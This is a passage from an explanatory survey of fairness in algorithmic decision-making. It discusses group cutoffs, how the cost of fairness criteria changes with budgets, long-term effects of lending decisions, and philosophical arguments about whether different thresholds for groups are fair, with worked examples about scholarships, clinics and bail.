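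If the best unconstrained rule already satisfies the limit, the second term disappears, and fairness makes learning no harder. Zeng and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. On census data about income, with a limit of 10 percentage points, the gap averaged 9.6 points over 1,000 repetitions and typically varied by about 0.3 points.

Cutoffs are especially hard to estimate for small groups. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* studies a simpler task, in which the true score of everyone in a sample is known and the penalty λ on the gap is fixed in advance. Under demographic parity, the cutoffs are 1/2 plus or minus λ/(2p), where p is the group's share of the pool. Only p has to be estimated, but when p is small, a small error in it changes the cutoff a lot.

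The paper's guarantee requires a sample size proportional to λ²/p⁴. With λ = 0.05, estimating the cutoff to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 900 people if the group makes up half of the pool, and about 550,000 if it makes up a tenth. The guarantee is very cautious. An ordinary normal approximation gives about 22,000 for the smaller group, which is still far more than the larger group needs. In practice, the decision maker also has to estimate the scores and find the price that gives the desired gap, and the guarantee covers neither step.

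### Scores that are good enough for any constraint

A decision maker often needs only scores that lead to decisions as good as those of any realistic alternative, even if they aren't the true scores. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) proves when this is possible under a budget and fairness constraints. The paper starts from a class of competing rules, such as all short checklists. It guarantees that cutoffs or similar rules based on the scores will do at least as well as any rule in the class that meets the constraints, up to a small error.

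For yes-or-no selection, the scores must be calibrated within each group and must satisfy group multiaccuracy. Group multiaccuracy means that, for every rule in the class, the scores of the people the rule would select in each group add up to the number of those people who have the outcome.

The proof compares the score-based rule with an arbitrary competitor that meets the constraints.

1. By multiaccuracy, the scores correctly predict how many successes the competitor would produce in each group.
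2. Replace the competitor with a rule that uses only group and score, and selects the same share of people at each score in each group. This fills the same number of places and has the same predicted successes.
3. Among all rules that use only group and score, the decision maker picks the one with the most predicted successes that meets the constraints. Its prediction is at least as high as the competitor's.
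4. By calibration within groups, this prediction is also correct.

The same steps show that if the constraints hold when calculated from the scores, they also hold in reality. The steps apply to a budget, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The decision maker can choose among these constraints after training the model, but the groups have to be known in advance.

If an official scores every white defendant at 20%, those scores can fail the multiaccuracy test. Suppose the class contains the rule "detain everyone with at least five prior arrests", and 40% of the white defendants it selects would reoffend. Their scores average only 20%, so the scores fail. But if no rule in the class uses prior arrests or anything related to them, the scores can pass, and the guarantee doesn't cover what a better-informed court could do.

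More complicated goals need stronger conditions. If the decision is an amount, such as the size of a loan, and the goal is convex in that amount, Hu and colleagues require multicalibration within each group, which roughly means applying the multiaccuracy test separately at each score. They also give counterexamples in which testing only the whole population, not each group, is not enough.

### Ranking people by the effect of selection

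Maximizing the number of successes among the people selected can be the wrong goal even if every score is exact. Some scholarship winners would have graduated anyway. If the fund wants more people to graduate, it should consider how much a scholarship raises each applicant's chance of graduating.

Suppose there are ten scholarships for these 20 applicants.

| Applicants | Chance of graduating with a scholarship | Chance without one | Effect |
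|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in group A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ten in group B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

If the fund ranks applicants by their chance of graduating with a scholarship, group A gets all ten scholarships. The fund can then expect nine graduates from A and two from B, or 11 in total. If it ranks them by how much a scholarship raises that chance, group B gets all ten, and the fund can expect 8.5 graduates from A and six from B, or 14.5 in total. The second ranking looks worse in the fund's annual report, because six scholarship holders graduate instead of nine.

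Write r₁(x) for the chance of the outcome with selection and r₀(x) for the chance without it. The expected share of the whole pool with the outcome is

E[r₀(X)] + E[d(X)(r₁(X) − r₀(X))].

The first term is the same for every rule, so the swapping argument applies to the effect, r₁ − r₀. The best unconstrained rule uses a single cutoff on the effect, and the best rule under demographic parity uses a separate cutoff for each group.

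Equal opportunity no longer leads to a constant cutoff for each group. Suppose it requires equal selection rates among people who would graduate with a scholarship. Then selecting someone in group A adds r₁ − r₀ − m − k r₁/(p_A q_A) to the total, where q_A is now the share of A who would graduate with a scholarship. Two people in A with the same effect, r₁ − r₀, can therefore get different decisions if their chances of graduating with a scholarship, r₁, differ.

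Ranking people by risk is right when risk determines the effect of the intervention. A jailed defendant can't commit crimes in the community, so the effect of detention on such crimes during that time equals the defendant's risk of committing them if released. But the riskiest people may respond less than others to supervision or a treatment programme. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly advise keeping risk estimates separate from decisions about what to do. For example, a 20% chance of violent crime doesn't determine whether a defendant needs jail, supervision or help.

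Corbett-Davies and colleagues define Y as the benefit of one action relative to the other, so Y can be an effect. In the scholarship case, Y would be 1 for someone who would graduate only with a scholarship. If scholarships never stop anyone from graduating, the probability that Y = 1 is exactly r₁ − r₀, and their theorem applies. But nobody observes this Y, since each applicant either gets a scholarship or does not. Estimating the effect requires data on comparable people who were treated differently, from a randomised trial or another source, whereas estimating r₁ requires only data on past scholarship holders who resemble the applicants.

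### When a person's value depends on who else is selected

Universities often want the best class, which may not consist of the best individual students, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out.

Individual scores can't capture such a goal. For example, say a research team has two places. It values each member's chance of success, and it gains another 0.4 if the members come from different fields. Yusuf, a mathematician, scores 0.7, and Zoe, a biologist, scores 0.5.

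| Other candidate | Value with Yusuf | Value with Zoe | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician at 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.7 | Zoe |
| A biologist at 0.8 | 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 1.3 | Yusuf |

Whether Yusuf or Zoe should get the second place depends on who has the first, so no score calculated for each of them separately can always give the right answer.

Group cutoffs are still optimal if the extra value depends only on how many people are selected from each group, because swapping people within a group doesn't change it. This holds even if the extra value per place falls as a group gets more places. Suppose the scholarship fund's trustees value each of the first 25 places for group B at an extra 0.3 successes, and each later one at an extra 0.1. Moving a place from A to B loses 0.2 successes, so they would move five places from A to B, changing the single-cutoff allocation to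 35 for A and 25 for B.

If field of study matters too, the same argument gives a cutoff for each combination of group and field. The argument fails when the value depends on which particular people are selected together. For example, a court might accept jailing either parent of a young child but not both, and no set of cutoffs on the parents' individual risks can express that.

### When decisions change later scores

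All of these goals concern a single round of decisions, but a loan also affects the borrower's next application. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) ask whether fairness criteria help the disadvantaged group when such later effects are taken into account.

In the model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while the scores of people who don't get loans stay the same. People with the same score are equally likely to repay, regardless of group. The model also assumes that any loan the bank expects to profit from raises the borrower's expected score. This is plausible because a bank can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest.

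If a score rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 100 after default, borrowing raises a person's expected score when their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it needs that chance to be at least 80% to avoid an expected loss. A disadvantaged group of 100 people might consist of 10 with a 90% chance of repaying, 10 with a 75% chance, 20 with a 60% chance and 60 with a 30% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

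| Share of the group that gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10% (the bank's own choice) | +3.5 |
| 20% | +4.75 |
| 40% | +2.75 |
| 50% | −2.75 |

The bank's own choice never lowers the group's average score, but it leaves out ten people who would benefit. A criterion that raises lending to 20% helps the group most. If lending rises above 32.5%, the group does worse than it would without the criterion, and above 45% its average score falls.

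Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Harm is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because it is then cheaper for a bank to make many bad loans to that group than to turn away profitable customers in the large one.

Neither criterion is always safer. If the groups' score distributions have the same shape but different averages, and the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, equal opportunity can avoid harm that demographic parity causes. But equal opportunity can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness constraint. This happens when the bank's own rule selects a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of those who would repay.

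The criteria are more likely to help if errors in the scores lead the bank to underestimate the disadvantaged group, because it then lends to too few of the group's members. Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the criteria and instead raising the group's average score as much as possible, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. The best rule is again a cutoff, but the bank needs a good model of how loans change scores.

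Their bank can make as many loans as it likes. If the number of loans is fixed, demographic parity means lending to the same share of each group, and the budget determines that share. In the example, a budget that covers 30% of the pool would raise the disadvantaged group's average score by 3.75 points, and only a budget above 45% would lower it. A limited budget therefore reduces the danger of lending too much, but it also means that each extra loan to one group leaves one fewer for the other.

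Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, extend this model to many rounds. They use a different fairness criterion, which requires that the gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions not exceed a limit α. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that the criterion can cost in any population.

In a single round, the best fair rule still has a cutoff for each group, but in the worst case the share of profit lost to the fairness limit α approaches 100% as α approaches zero. This remains true even when the two groups' score distributions are almost identical, if the decision maker may not select people who would, on average, both be worse off and cause a loss. For example, suppose the groups start with the same average, and the only profitable borrowers are a few people in group A. Lending to them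 raises A's average, so a strict enough limit rules out most of that lending and most of the profit. The loss for a typical population may be much smaller.

The price can almost vanish over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang study a policy that invests in people whose scores should rise if selected, even if selecting them loses money at first. Scores have a maximum, so the gap between the groups closes as people in both approach it. Those people also become profitable to select, and the early losses matter less as the number of rounds grows.

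The assumptions behind this result are strong. In the main version, everyone worth investing in must already have a very small chance of failing, and each success must cut that chance by at least two thirds. People at the maximum score never fail. The advantaged group's lead must lie among the people worth investing in, and α must be large enough to allow any gap that remains because of people the policy never selects. A second version drops the conditions on failure but assumes that each person makes many attempts before their score changes. It also assumes that the expected change is a positive whole number at every score, which, taken literally, means that selection would harm nobody.

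Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, using chances of success that did not meet all of the assumptions. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit. It also earned more than two policies that limited the gap in every round.

The policy equalises average scores, not selection or error rates, so these results don't show that the losses from demographic parity or equal opportunity become small in the long run. Jabbari and Wang also leave out limits on resources. A fund with 60 scholarships a year can't support everyone who would improve, and each scholarship it awards for long-term potential is one that a stronger applicant doesn't get that year. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe another way separate cutoffs might make up for their early losses. In Lily Hu and Yiling Chen's model of the labour market,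 separate cutoffs encourage members of an under-represented group to invest in education and training, until the groups no longer need different cutoffs.

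## How does the cost of fairness change with the budget?

The loss from demographic parity depends on how many places the scholarship fund has. With its 60 places, the fund loses two of its 44 expected successes. With 20 it would lose none, because each group has ten people with a 0.8 chance of success. With 200 it would also lose none, because there would be a place for everyone.

### Binding and slack budgets

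A budget is binding if the decision maker would select more people given more places. Every extra place for one group then comes from another. A budget is slack if places remain after everyone worth selecting has one. The decision maker can then equalise selection rates by selecting more people from one group or by turning away people in the other who would have benefited.

Suppose the fund has 100 scholarships but considers one worthwhile only if the recipient has at least a 50% chance of graduating. It values each scholarship at the recipient's chance of graduating minus 0.5. A single cutoff at 50% selects 40 people from A and 20 from B, and leaves 40 scholarships unused. The fund could equalize selection rates in several ways.

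| Places for A | Places for B | Change in successes | Change in the cost of scholarships | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | +6 | +10 | 4 |
| 30 | 30 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | −14 | −10 | 4 |

Selecting 40 from each group is called levelling up, because B gains 20 scholarships and nobody loses one. Selecting 20 from each is called levelling down, because 20 people in A lose scholarships and nobody gains one in B. The fund's measure rates these options as equally bad, but the applicants would not. The fund does best by selecting 30 from each group, which still takes scholarships from ten people in A even though 40 go unused. So when the budget is slack, the best group cutoffs for the decision maker can involve some levelling down.

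The budget does not limit diabetes screening, because the United States could afford to test every adult regularly. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the diabetes risk of about 18,000 people. The best single cutoff, a risk of 1.5%, would select about 85% of them for screening, ranging from 76% of White patients to 93% of Asian patients.

Testing 85% of each group would require cutoffs of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, even though nobody else needs that test. Equalising false negative rates has a similar effect. The single cutoff misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Cutoffs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would miss 0.7% of those with diabetes in each group. Doctors could instead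 close the gap by testing more White patients rather than fewer Asian patients, but most of the added tests would do more harm than good.

Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads so that their audiences would be more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change reduced the imbalance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's compliance measures do not prevent the total number of views from falling.

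A single cutoff can level down too. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) choose one cutoff for everyone, subject to a cap on the share selected and a penalty on the gap in true positive rates. On the COMPAS data with a cap of 25%, raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the gap from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but lowered recall, the true positive rate for the whole pool, from 32.5% to 26.2%. Changing a single cutoff can't move places between groups without changing how many people are selected, so the gap narrowed only because the rule left places empty.

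Singh and colleagues also counted how often the cap determined the cutoff across several datasets, models and sets of weights. It did so in 98.7% of cases with a cap of 10%, 80.8% with a cap of 25% and 42.1% with a cap of 40%. These percentages depend on the weights tested, so they don't show how often budgets determine cutoffs in practice.

### Helping the worst-off group with a fixed number of places

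Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues suggested avoiding levelling down by limiting the harm to each group instead of requiring equal harm. For the fund, harm could be measured as the share of capable people who miss out. Under the single cutoff, this share is 35% in A and 56% in B. With enough money, the fund could reduce B's share to 35% by awarding about 24 more scholarships to B, without taking any from A.

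Goethals and colleagues prove that under a binding budget, minimizing the harm to the worst-off group makes harm equal across groups. They assume that a group's harm falls whenever it gets more places. Giving any unused places to the worst-off group then reduces the greatest harm, and so does moving a place to it from a better-off group. The greatest harm is therefore as low as possible only when every place is used and harm is equal across groups.

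With 60 scholarships, this process ends with about 46% of capable people in each group missing out, which is the equal opportunity solution. Group A does worse than before, but every place it loses goes to group B. The argument doesn't work for harms such as low precision, because precision usually falls as a group receives more places.

The decision maker can also respond to a binding budget by expanding it. Under demographic parity, each scholarship beyond the 60th adds about 0.4 successes, so 65 scholarships would bring the fund back to 44 successes. Goethals and colleagues note that adding resources for a disadvantaged group is often politically easier than taking them from an advantaged one. But adding places may not be enough to satisfy some criteria. If a group's scores are bad enough, the decision maker might have to select the whole group to equalise true positive rates, and even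 that may not equalise precision.

The budget can also be an amount of money, and some people may cost more to help than others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a programme that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents live farther from the court on average, so their rides cost more. The best allocation gets 730 more people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides gets 710 more people to court, about 3% fewer.

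### Why the cost can rise and then fall

Returning to a fund that wants as many successes as possible, the loss from demographic parity changes with the number of scholarships as follows.

| Scholarships | Successes with a single cutoff | Successes under parity | Loss | Loss as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 32 | 30 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 60 | 44 | 42 | 2 | 4.5% |
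| 90 | 56 | 53 | 3 | 5.4% |
| 120 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 0% |

Goethals and colleagues explain this pattern by counting swaps. If two rules select the same number of people, a series of swaps turns one selection into the other. The cost of fairness is therefore the share of the pool that loses a place, multiplied by the average loss per swap. With 60 scholarships, ten of the 200 applicants lose a place, and each swap loses 0.2 successes.

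The share of the pool that loses a place can't exceed the share selected, because only selected people have a place to lose. It also can't exceed the share passed over, because each swap gives a place to someone who was passed over. So if the fund selects almost nobody or almost everybody, few swaps are possible, and the loss must be small compared with the size of the pool.

Each swap loses at most one success, so recall falls by at most the share swapped divided by the base rate. For the fund with 60 scholarships, the limit is 5% divided by 39%, or about 13 percentage points, while the actual loss is 2.6 points. Accuracy can fall by at most twice the share swapped, because one swap can turn two correct decisions into two mistakes. Goethals and colleagues give a limit of only the share swapped, which is too low.

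Precision is different because it divides successes by the number of places. If the fund has two scholarships and gives both to people who fail instead of people who succeed, precision falls from 100% to 0%, however large the pool is. So when places are scarce, a small number of swaps doesn't guarantee a small loss in precision.

### Six datasets at every budget

Goethals and colleagues then measured the loss in precision on six public datasets at selection rates from 1% to 100%. They trained a model on each dataset and compared a single cutoff with group cutoffs that selected the same number of people. The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over all selection rates.

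| Dataset | Outcome | Gap in base rates | Loss under demographic parity | Loss under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | 19.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS | Low risk of reoffending | 24.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Dutch census | High-level occupation | 29.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | 19.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | Wearing earrings in a photograph | 29.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
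| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin cancer | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

These averages combine budgets with very different losses in precision. The loss was greatest at low selection rates in four of the datasets, at medium rates in the Dutch census, and at high rates in the law school data, where 89% of students pass. Goethals and colleagues describe the loss as typically bell-shaped, with its peak near the share that the model would select without a budget.

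They conclude that many earlier studies, including Menon and Williamson's, overestimate the cost at other budgets. That warning is fair for recall and accuracy, but precision often suffers most when places are scarce. It is also a reason not to apply estimates made at one budget, such as those for Broward County, to another, but it does not show that the earlier figures are wrong.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggested that the cost of fairness is almost zero when a programme can help very few people. Goethals and colleagues agree only if the base rate is much higher than the selection rate and the model is good. The scholarship example shows why. With 20 places, parity doesn't reduce the expected number of successes, because both groups have enough applicants who score 0.8. If B's ten best applicants scored 0.6, parity would reduce expected successes from 16 to 14, a loss of 12.5%.

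Goethals and colleagues altered the Adult data one property at a time to find out what drives the cost of fairness. The cost fell when they brought the groups' base rates closer together or made the disadvantaged group smaller. It also fell when they added noise to everyone's features, because a less accurate model leaves less performance to lose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found the same effect of base rates in simulated ad delivery, where fairness criteria changed more decisions when the base rates of men and women differed more.

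Changing the budget can also make a fair model unfair. Goethals and colleagues applied three standard methods for reducing unfairness to the Adult data and changed the share of people selected. The gap in selection rates varied widely, so a model that looked fair at its default cutoff could be quite unfair with fewer or more places.

### When scores are less informative for one group

The cost of fairness was lower for equal opportunity than for demographic parity in all six datasets. Bachmat and Livni Navon describe a situation in which it is much higher for equal opportunity.

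Suppose a clinic has 20 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people each, and 50 people in each group have a disease. The clinic has detailed medical records for group A, so it can identify 50 people with an 80% chance of having the disease. Everyone else in A has about a 1% chance. The clinic has almost no records for group B, so it gives everyone in B the same estimate of 5%.

| Rule | Appointments for A | Appointments for B | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Total |
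|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 20 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Demographic parity | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.2 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Since the groups have the same number of cases, equal opportunity requires the clinic to find as many in one as in the other. An appointment in B is one sixteenth as likely to find a case, so B needs 16 times as many appointments. The clinic therefore has to give about 94% of all its appointments to people in B, whom it chooses at random.

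Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a general version for groups with equal base rates. Suppose that, for every score in some high range, a larger share of A than of B scores above it, and that places are few enough for all cutoffs to fall in that range. Then equal opportunity gives B at least as high a selection rate as A, whereas demographic parity would make the rates equal. In the scholarship example, equal opportunity gave B a lower selection rate than A because B had a lower base rate.

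They measure the price of fairness as a ratio, dividing successes without the criterion by successes with it. In the clinic, the price is 8.5. If A's best candidates have a score of s and everyone in B has a score of β, the price of equal opportunity is

(1 + s/β) / 2,

provided that the places don't run past A's best candidates. With s at 0.8 and β at 0.5% instead of 5%, it is 80.5. As β approaches zero the price grows without limit.

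### Two criteria with a bounded price

Proportional fairness, which Bachmat and Livni Navon adapt from research on dividing resources, is a compromise between total successes and equality. For two groups of the same size, it maximises the product of their successes. Moving a place from one group to the other is then worthwhile if it raises the receiving group's successes by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

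If group A gets *a* appointments, the clinic maximises 0.8*a* × 0.05(20 − *a*), which is greatest when *a* is 10, and it then finds 8.5 cases. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two equal-sized groups and calibrated scores, proportional fairness always keeps at least half of the successes. With unequal groups, one group loses places under the criterion, and the guaranteed fraction is that group's share of the pool. If that group is a tenth of the pool, only a tenth of the successes are guaranteed.

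Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, starts from how many cases the clinic could find in each group if that group had every appointment. Here that is 16 in A and one in B. The proposal requires the clinic to find the same fraction of those cases in each group, which again means ten appointments each.

With m groups, this criterion keeps at least 1/m of the successes that the best unconstrained rule produces. If each group fills an equal share of the places with its highest scorers, it gets at least 1/m of the successes it could get with every place, so a common fraction of 1/m is always possible. The successes each group could get with every place add up to at least the total under the best unconstrained rule, because no group does better under that rule than it would with every place.

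For the scholarship fund, these criteria lose fewer successes than ordinary equal opportunity, which yields 42.3. Proportional fairness gives A 32.5 places and yields 42.5 successes. Achievable equal opportunity gives A 33.6 places and yields 42.7.

They limit the cost of fairness by allowing unequal true positive rates when scores are poor. The clinic would then find 16% of the cases in group A and 1% of those in group B. Someone who adopted equal opportunity to protect people with sparse records could reasonably object to this gap.

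### Small losses that are large in proportion

Goethals and colleagues show that the cost of fairness must be small when places are very scarce, while Bachmat and Livni Navon show that it can be enormous. Both results hold because they divide the loss by different quantities. Here is how the clinic's loss under equal opportunity changes as the number of appointments falls.

| Appointments | Cases found with a single cutoff | Cases found under equal opportunity | Loss as a share of all 2,000 people | Price as a ratio |
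|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 4.7 | 1.8% | 8.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 1.9 | 0.7% | 8.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 8.5 |

A clinic with five appointments can lose at most five cases, a tiny share of the population, but it loses nearly nine tenths of what the programme could have achieved. That fraction is more useful for deciding whether the programme is still worth running, while the number of missed cases is better for comparing the loss with other harms, such as those of unequal treatment.

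In simulations by Bachmat and Livni Navon, a fairness criterion led to a larger loss of cases at the larger budget, but a smaller percentage loss. They used max-min fairness, which maximises successes per person in the worse-off group and matches equal opportunity when base rates are equal. With places for 1% of the population, the criterion reduced the number of cases found from 160 to 110 per million people, a loss of 31%. With places for 15%, it reduced the number from 1,170 to 1,080, a loss of 8%. The simulations also used different score distributions, so the budget does not explain all of the difference.

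The papers also studied different kinds of data. In all six datasets, unlike in the clinic example, the models ranked people almost equally well in both groups. When Goethals and colleagues added noise only to the disadvantaged group's data, the cost of fairness rose, and it rose faster for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, as the clinic example would suggest.

Allowing some inequality can greatly reduce the price of fairness. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2019) studies how to divide a resource between regions without knowing how many people will need it. If the resource is divisible and people's chances of getting help may differ by up to α between regions, the price of fairness is at most 1/α. If they may differ by up to 10 percentage points, for example, it is at most 10.

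If the clinic allows the true positive rates in A and B to differ by up to 10 points, it can find 6.3 cases with 20 appointments instead of 1.9. With five appointments and a single cutoff, it finds 8% of the cases in A and none in B. This 8-point gap is within the tolerance, so the clinic can meet the criterion without finding fewer cases overall or any in B.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue for comparing groups by the ratio of their selection rates when places are scarce. In their simulation, two groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by half a standard deviation. A single cutoff that selects half of the pool selects about 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A cutoff that selects 5% of the pool selects 7.4% of the first group and 2.6% of the second. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio grows from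 1.5 to 2.8.

They found the same tendency in estimated risk scores for US breast cancer patients and for 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system. Adding noise to the scores made the ratios smaller. Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could group people into broad bands and hold lotteries within them. Such lotteries would narrow the gaps, but by Lipton and colleagues' argument, group cutoffs with the same selection rates would produce at least as many successes.

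### An estimate at three budgets

In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of equal selection rates at several budgets. They imagine a dating platform that decides which users AI agents will contact on behalf of other users. A success is a contact that the recipient welcomes. The contacts are hypothetical, but the chances of success come from a survey of 2,499 users of a real platform. Women in the survey were less receptive than men on average.

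| Share of users contacted | Women's contact rate relative to men's, without parity | Loss of welcome contacts under parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 66% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.2% |

The losses are small because the people who change places have similar scores, even though the groups' averages differ. The number of welcome contacts lost also falls as the budget grows from 10% to 50%, so if the loss follows a bell curve, it peaks at a small budget.

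The estimates rely on survey answers, and two of the four authors work for the company Fleamily. The selection is also unusual because the people selected are contacted, which is unpleasant for those who don't want it. If 10% of users were contacted, and men and women were contacted at equal rates, women would receive about 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men. Equalising unwanted contacts instead would mean contacting women at 70% of the rate for men.

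## Is it fair to hold groups to different cutoffs?

The theorems identify the best way to meet a fairness criterion once a decision maker has chosen one, but whether to adopt a criterion at all is a moral question. For the scholarship fund, meeting demographic parity means moving ten places from people in group A who each have a 0.6 chance of graduating to people in group B who each have a 0.4 chance.

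### Treating equal risks alike

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that people with the same risk should usually get the same decision, whichever group they belong to. They also argue that a single well-chosen cutoff maximises a natural measure of welfare in every group. The welfare claim holds for diabetes screening, where separate cutoffs led to wrong decisions for some people in both groups. It doesn't hold for the fund, because each extra place for one group comes from the other. Group B has 14 expected successes under the single cutoff and 18 under demographic parity. When places are limited, a single cutoff has to be justified by the total number of successes or by fairness between individuals.

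In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure fairness between individuals by the share of people who get a different decision than they would under a single cutoff on the true score. Under demographic parity, that is 20 of the fund's 200 applicants, or 10%. They also warn that a criterion for one trait can hurt people who are disadvantaged in another way. For example, if most of the ten people in group A who lose their places are women, a rule meant to help a racial minority does so mainly at the expense of women.

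Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that the cutoff matters morally because it reflects how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If jailing a harmless defendant is four times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, a court should detain only people whose risk is above 80%. A court that sets a lower cutoff for one group treats needless detention of that group's members as less serious. Inflated scores for one group have the same effect. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, a court that uses 8 as the cutoff for everyone is unknowingly applying a lower risk cutoff to black defendants.

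Long accepts separate cutoffs when errors harm one group more than another. He sees many reasons to think that pretrial detention does more damage to black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher cutoff for them. But he denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves, and says that similar arguments apply to false negative rates.

His main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In each section, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct.

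| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A-quality papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A-quality paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher used the same procedure there. Long argues that if a difference in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a valid complaint based on it, so the difference does not by itself make the procedure unfair.

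Long also says, less convincingly, that Filbert's risk of error was 20% in either section. That figure is the chance that a B is wrong, while Filbert asks about the chance that an A-quality paper gets a B. A better answer is that the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in Section 1. If the grading is identical, the rates can differ only because more of Section 2's A-quality papers are hard to tell from Bs, and Filbert's paper would have been just as hard to judge in either section.

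Long's second argument is that equalising false positive rates can require absurd adjustments. Suppose a programme gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County have a higher base rate of rearrest than white defendants, so equalising false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for them. The programme would then refuse some black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk.

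Changing a defendant's race is harder to imagine than moving a student to another course section. A white defendant with the same record would get the same score, but a black defendant's record might have been shorter if police had patrolled his neighbourhood less, so he may have a reason to wish he had been born white. But his complaint would be about policing and the record it produced, and the false positive rate would at most be a sign of that problem.

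### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) asks which of eleven statistical criteria a predictive algorithm must satisfy to avoid being unfair to people because of their group. The criteria include calibration within groups, equal error rates, equal precision and demographic parity. He describes an algorithm that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

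1. Everyone receives a coin at random. Each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads, and the coins differ.
2. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B.
3. An algorithm reads each person's label and uses it as their score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.
4. The algorithm uses only the relevant information and ignores the room, and no other algorithm has as high an expected accuracy. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair.
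5. Suppose room A happens to contain 12 people with coins at 0.75 and eight at 0.125, while room B contains ten at 0.6 and ten at 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

Ten of the 20 people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other figures are not.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
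| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates every criterion except calibration within groups. If the algorithm is fair, none of the criteria it violates is necessary for fairness. The rooms differ on those criteria because room A has more clear cases, which is the problem of infra-marginality again. Hedden keeps calibration because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's room.

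The argument is about predictions, but it also applies to decisions under a budget. Suppose there are 22 prizes and the aim is to give them to people whose coins will land heads. A single cutoff gives them to the 12 people with a 0.75 chance of heads and the ten with a 0.6 chance, for 15 expected heads. Equalizing selection rates between the rooms would move one prize from someone in room A with a 0.75 chance to someone in room B with a 0.4 chance, lowering the expected heads to 14.65. The person who loses the prize could reasonably ask why the rooms should matter.

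Hedden acknowledges that race and sex differ from rooms, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there did not affect their coins. He also allows that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair algorithm can have bad consequences for a disadvantaged group. He lists different risk thresholds for different groups among the possible remedies for such consequences, so someone can accept his whole argument and still favour separate cutoffs.

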